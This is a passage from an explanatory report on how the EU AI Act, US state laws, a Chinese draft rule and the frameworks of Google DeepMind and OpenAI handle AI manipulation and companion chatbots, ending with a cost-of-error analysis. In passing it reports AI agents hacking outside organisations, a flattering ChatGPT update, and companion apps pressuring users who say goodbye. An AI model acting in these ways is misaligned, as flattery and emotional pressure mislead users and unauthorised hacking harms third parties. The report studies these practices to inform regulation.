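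Nobody seems to have been fined under either manipulation ban by early December 2026. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September that Denmark's digital agency had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in industries including telemarketing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, not manipulation. The AI Office also has limited capacity to test models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

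Italy's data protection authority has already used an older law to fine the company behind Replika, a companion app, €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages properly. The authority didn't have to show that the chatbot had manipulated anyone.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. The amendments postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but left both manipulation bans unchanged, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They also banned AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) attributes the new ban to a scandal over Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people.

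The new ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and is much easier to enforce. An authority must show that a company offered a system for making such images, or that the system could foreseeably make them and lacked adequate safeguards. It needn't prove that the images distorted a decision or caused significant harm. Lawmakers could leave out those tests because the wrong is making the image without consent. Manipulation is harder to define by the act alone, since an appeal to guilt or fear can also be a fair warning.

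### Testing the most capable models

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, without waiting for complaints. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 names four that every signatory must consider, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

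These rules apply without anyone having to identify a victim. The developer must evaluate the model, decide what level of risk is acceptable, explain its safeguards to the AI Office and report serious incidents. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must deal with systemic risks either way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

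This approach suits the evidence on political persuasion better than Article 5 does. A ten-point shift of opinion in one person may do no harm, but a model that could produce it in millions would deserve attention. Developers can measure such shifts with experiments like Hackenburg and colleagues'. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that these results can greatly overstate the effect in ordinary use, so developers also need to estimate how many people would have these conversations.

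The code has a gap for small models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power, so a political campaign could avoid these duties by using a small model and making it more persuasive with the kind of reply-picking software that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users they are dealing with AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has generally had to label it. To prove a breach, a regulator only has to show that the notice or label was missing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) presents these duties as a way to reduce deception and manipulation.

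The disclosure duty addresses a real deception. A company that let AI accounts pose as trauma counsellors on a forum, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit, would break the rule even if the accounts persuaded nobody. But an AI label doesn't seem to weaken a message, and it leaves out what the user may most need to know. People in the eight-week experiment already knew they were using an AI assistant, and a label wouldn't have told them about its secret instructions.

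### Laws on companion chatbots

American states have written narrower rules. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires the companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. The companions must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar suicide-prevention requirement. For users the company knows are children, it also requires reminders every three hours that include a suggestion to take a break.

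In New York, the state's attorney general enforces the law by showing that a company lacked the required protocol or notice. California also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) notes that they can do so without waiting for a regulator. It also lists a Connecticut law and settlements in five wrongful-death cases.

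These laws aim to prevent the most serious harm, although nobody has yet measured whether the required referrals do so. They don't address the effect that researchers have measured best, that of a companion's pleas when users try to leave. A companion app can display the notice, offer a crisis line to users who need one, and still send those pleas to everyone else. An early version of the California bill would have restricted features that encourage excessive use, such as unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that restriction.

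The Texas law depends on intent. Since January 2026, it has banned developing or deploying an AI system with the deliberate aim of inciting people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. An earlier bill copied much of the EU's language on manipulation, but the final law omits it. The law is clear and poses little threat to ordinary speech, but it would rarely apply. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user because it has learned to agree with everybody, the company behind it doesn't have the required intent.

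China's internet regulator proposed the most detailed rules in December 2025, in a draft on AI that imitates human personalities. The draft would forbid companies from designing services to replace users' social lives or make them dependent, and would ban "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions. A service would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human would have to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

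One clause of the draft addresses companion apps that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. It would require the services to offer an easy way to leave and forbid them from obstructing users who try. An inspector could check this by saying goodbye to the app a few hundred times, much as De Freitas and colleagues did. The term "emotional traps" is far vaguer, and other parts of the draft would restrict political content, so a government could use the same rules to suppress harmless speech. Requiring services to watch for emotional distress would also mean monitoring intimate conversations more closely.

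### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI decided

AI companies have their own lists of dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 two of the largest companies moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. A model would reach the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in a way reasonably expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The company said the change built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and it treated the threshold as exploratory.

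The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show what testing for this threshold might involve and how hard it would be to tell when a model has reached it. Gemini changed many people's choices between imaginary investment funds, but that result doesn't show how much harm would follow if a fraudster used it on real savers. The company has to estimate that harm itself, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

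OpenAI had tracked persuasion as one of four main risks since 2023, but removed it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said persuasion didn't fit the framework, which was for severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

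This is a reasonable reading of the evidence if the question is whether a chatbot could talk a population into catastrophe. But the definition also excludes swinging an election, and it excludes suicides unless they number in the thousands. Ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI released the flattering ChatGPT update that it soon had to withdraw. Google DeepMind's threshold probably wouldn't have covered that update either, since nobody was misusing the model. OpenAI still has to assess manipulation for European regulators because it signed the EU's code, even though it dropped persuasion from its own list.

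### Too high or too vague

Some critics think the EU's requirement of significant harm leaves people unprotected. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that manipulation often does damage gradually, without any single event serious enough to cross a threshold. They were also unimpressed by the Commission's example of a prohibited system, which used an inaudible sound to keep lorry drivers driving longer than was safe. The final text is broader than the version they criticised, and the Commission now accepts that harm can accumulate, but a regulator must still link that harm to the technique. The Future of Privacy Forum still considers the threshold high.

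Others worry that it is unclear what the law forbids. heise online's *AI Act in practice* notes that the Act contains many undefined legal terms. The Future of Privacy Forum says the European Commission's test of whether a technique influences how someone forms values and opinions is highly subjective. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, so the guidelines can't settle such questions.

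Both complaints can be right, and fixing one makes the other worse. The EU's description of manipulation is so vague that, without the requirement of significant harm, it might cover most of commercial life, including every advertisement with a hint of urgency. A rule against a specific tactic, such as obstructing a user who wants to leave, avoids this problem because it can be precise without requiring serious harm. But companies can switch to a different tactic, and the most effective farewell in the experiments, "one more thing", might not count as obstruction.

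### The cost of each mistake

A regulator can err by restricting something harmless or by allowing something harmful. Suppose it is considering a ban on AI systems that put emotional pressure on users who say goodbye. If the pressure is harmless, the ban does a little harm to companies and users, say 1 unit. If the pressure does real damage over time, allowing it does 10 units of harm.

| Decision | Cost if the practice is harmless | Cost if the practice is harmful |
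|---|---|---|
| Ban it | 1 | 0 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 10 |

If *p* is the probability that the practice is harmful, a ban has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and leaving the practice alone has an expected loss of 10*p*. The ban is the better choice when *p* is above about 9 per cent. If the ban would prevent only half of the harm, because companies find other ways to keep people talking, this threshold rises to about 17 per cent.

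A ban on persuasive political chatbots would stop people from hearing accurate arguments they might want to hear, and a government could enforce it against its opponents. If wrongly banning these chatbots does three times as much harm as wrongly allowing them, a ban makes sense only if the regulator is more than 75 per cent sure that they are harmful. The evidence so far doesn't justify anything near that confidence for chatbots that are open about their purpose.

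These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about them, but they show why it is a mistake to use one standard of proof for all AI manipulation. A restriction that would silence someone should require much stronger proof than one that would do little harm. Vague wording and large fines make a mistaken restriction more harmful, because cautious developers will also remove lawful features that resemble the banned ones.

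The calculation leaves out wrongs that don't depend on consequences. A rule against secretly instructing an assistant to argue for one side can be justified even if the assistant changes no one's mind, because users are entitled to know whose interests it serves. Someone who regards free speech as a right also won't accept that enough expected harm can outweigh it.

The missing information about the guilty goodbye would be easy to get. A companion app could give a randomly chosen half of its adult users a polite farewell for three months, then compare how well the two halves sleep, how often they see friends and how many want to use the app less. Regulators could ask for such a trial before deciding on a ban. If they thought the probability of harm was already well above 9 per cent, they could ban the guilty goodbye first and let a company that disagreed produce the evidence.
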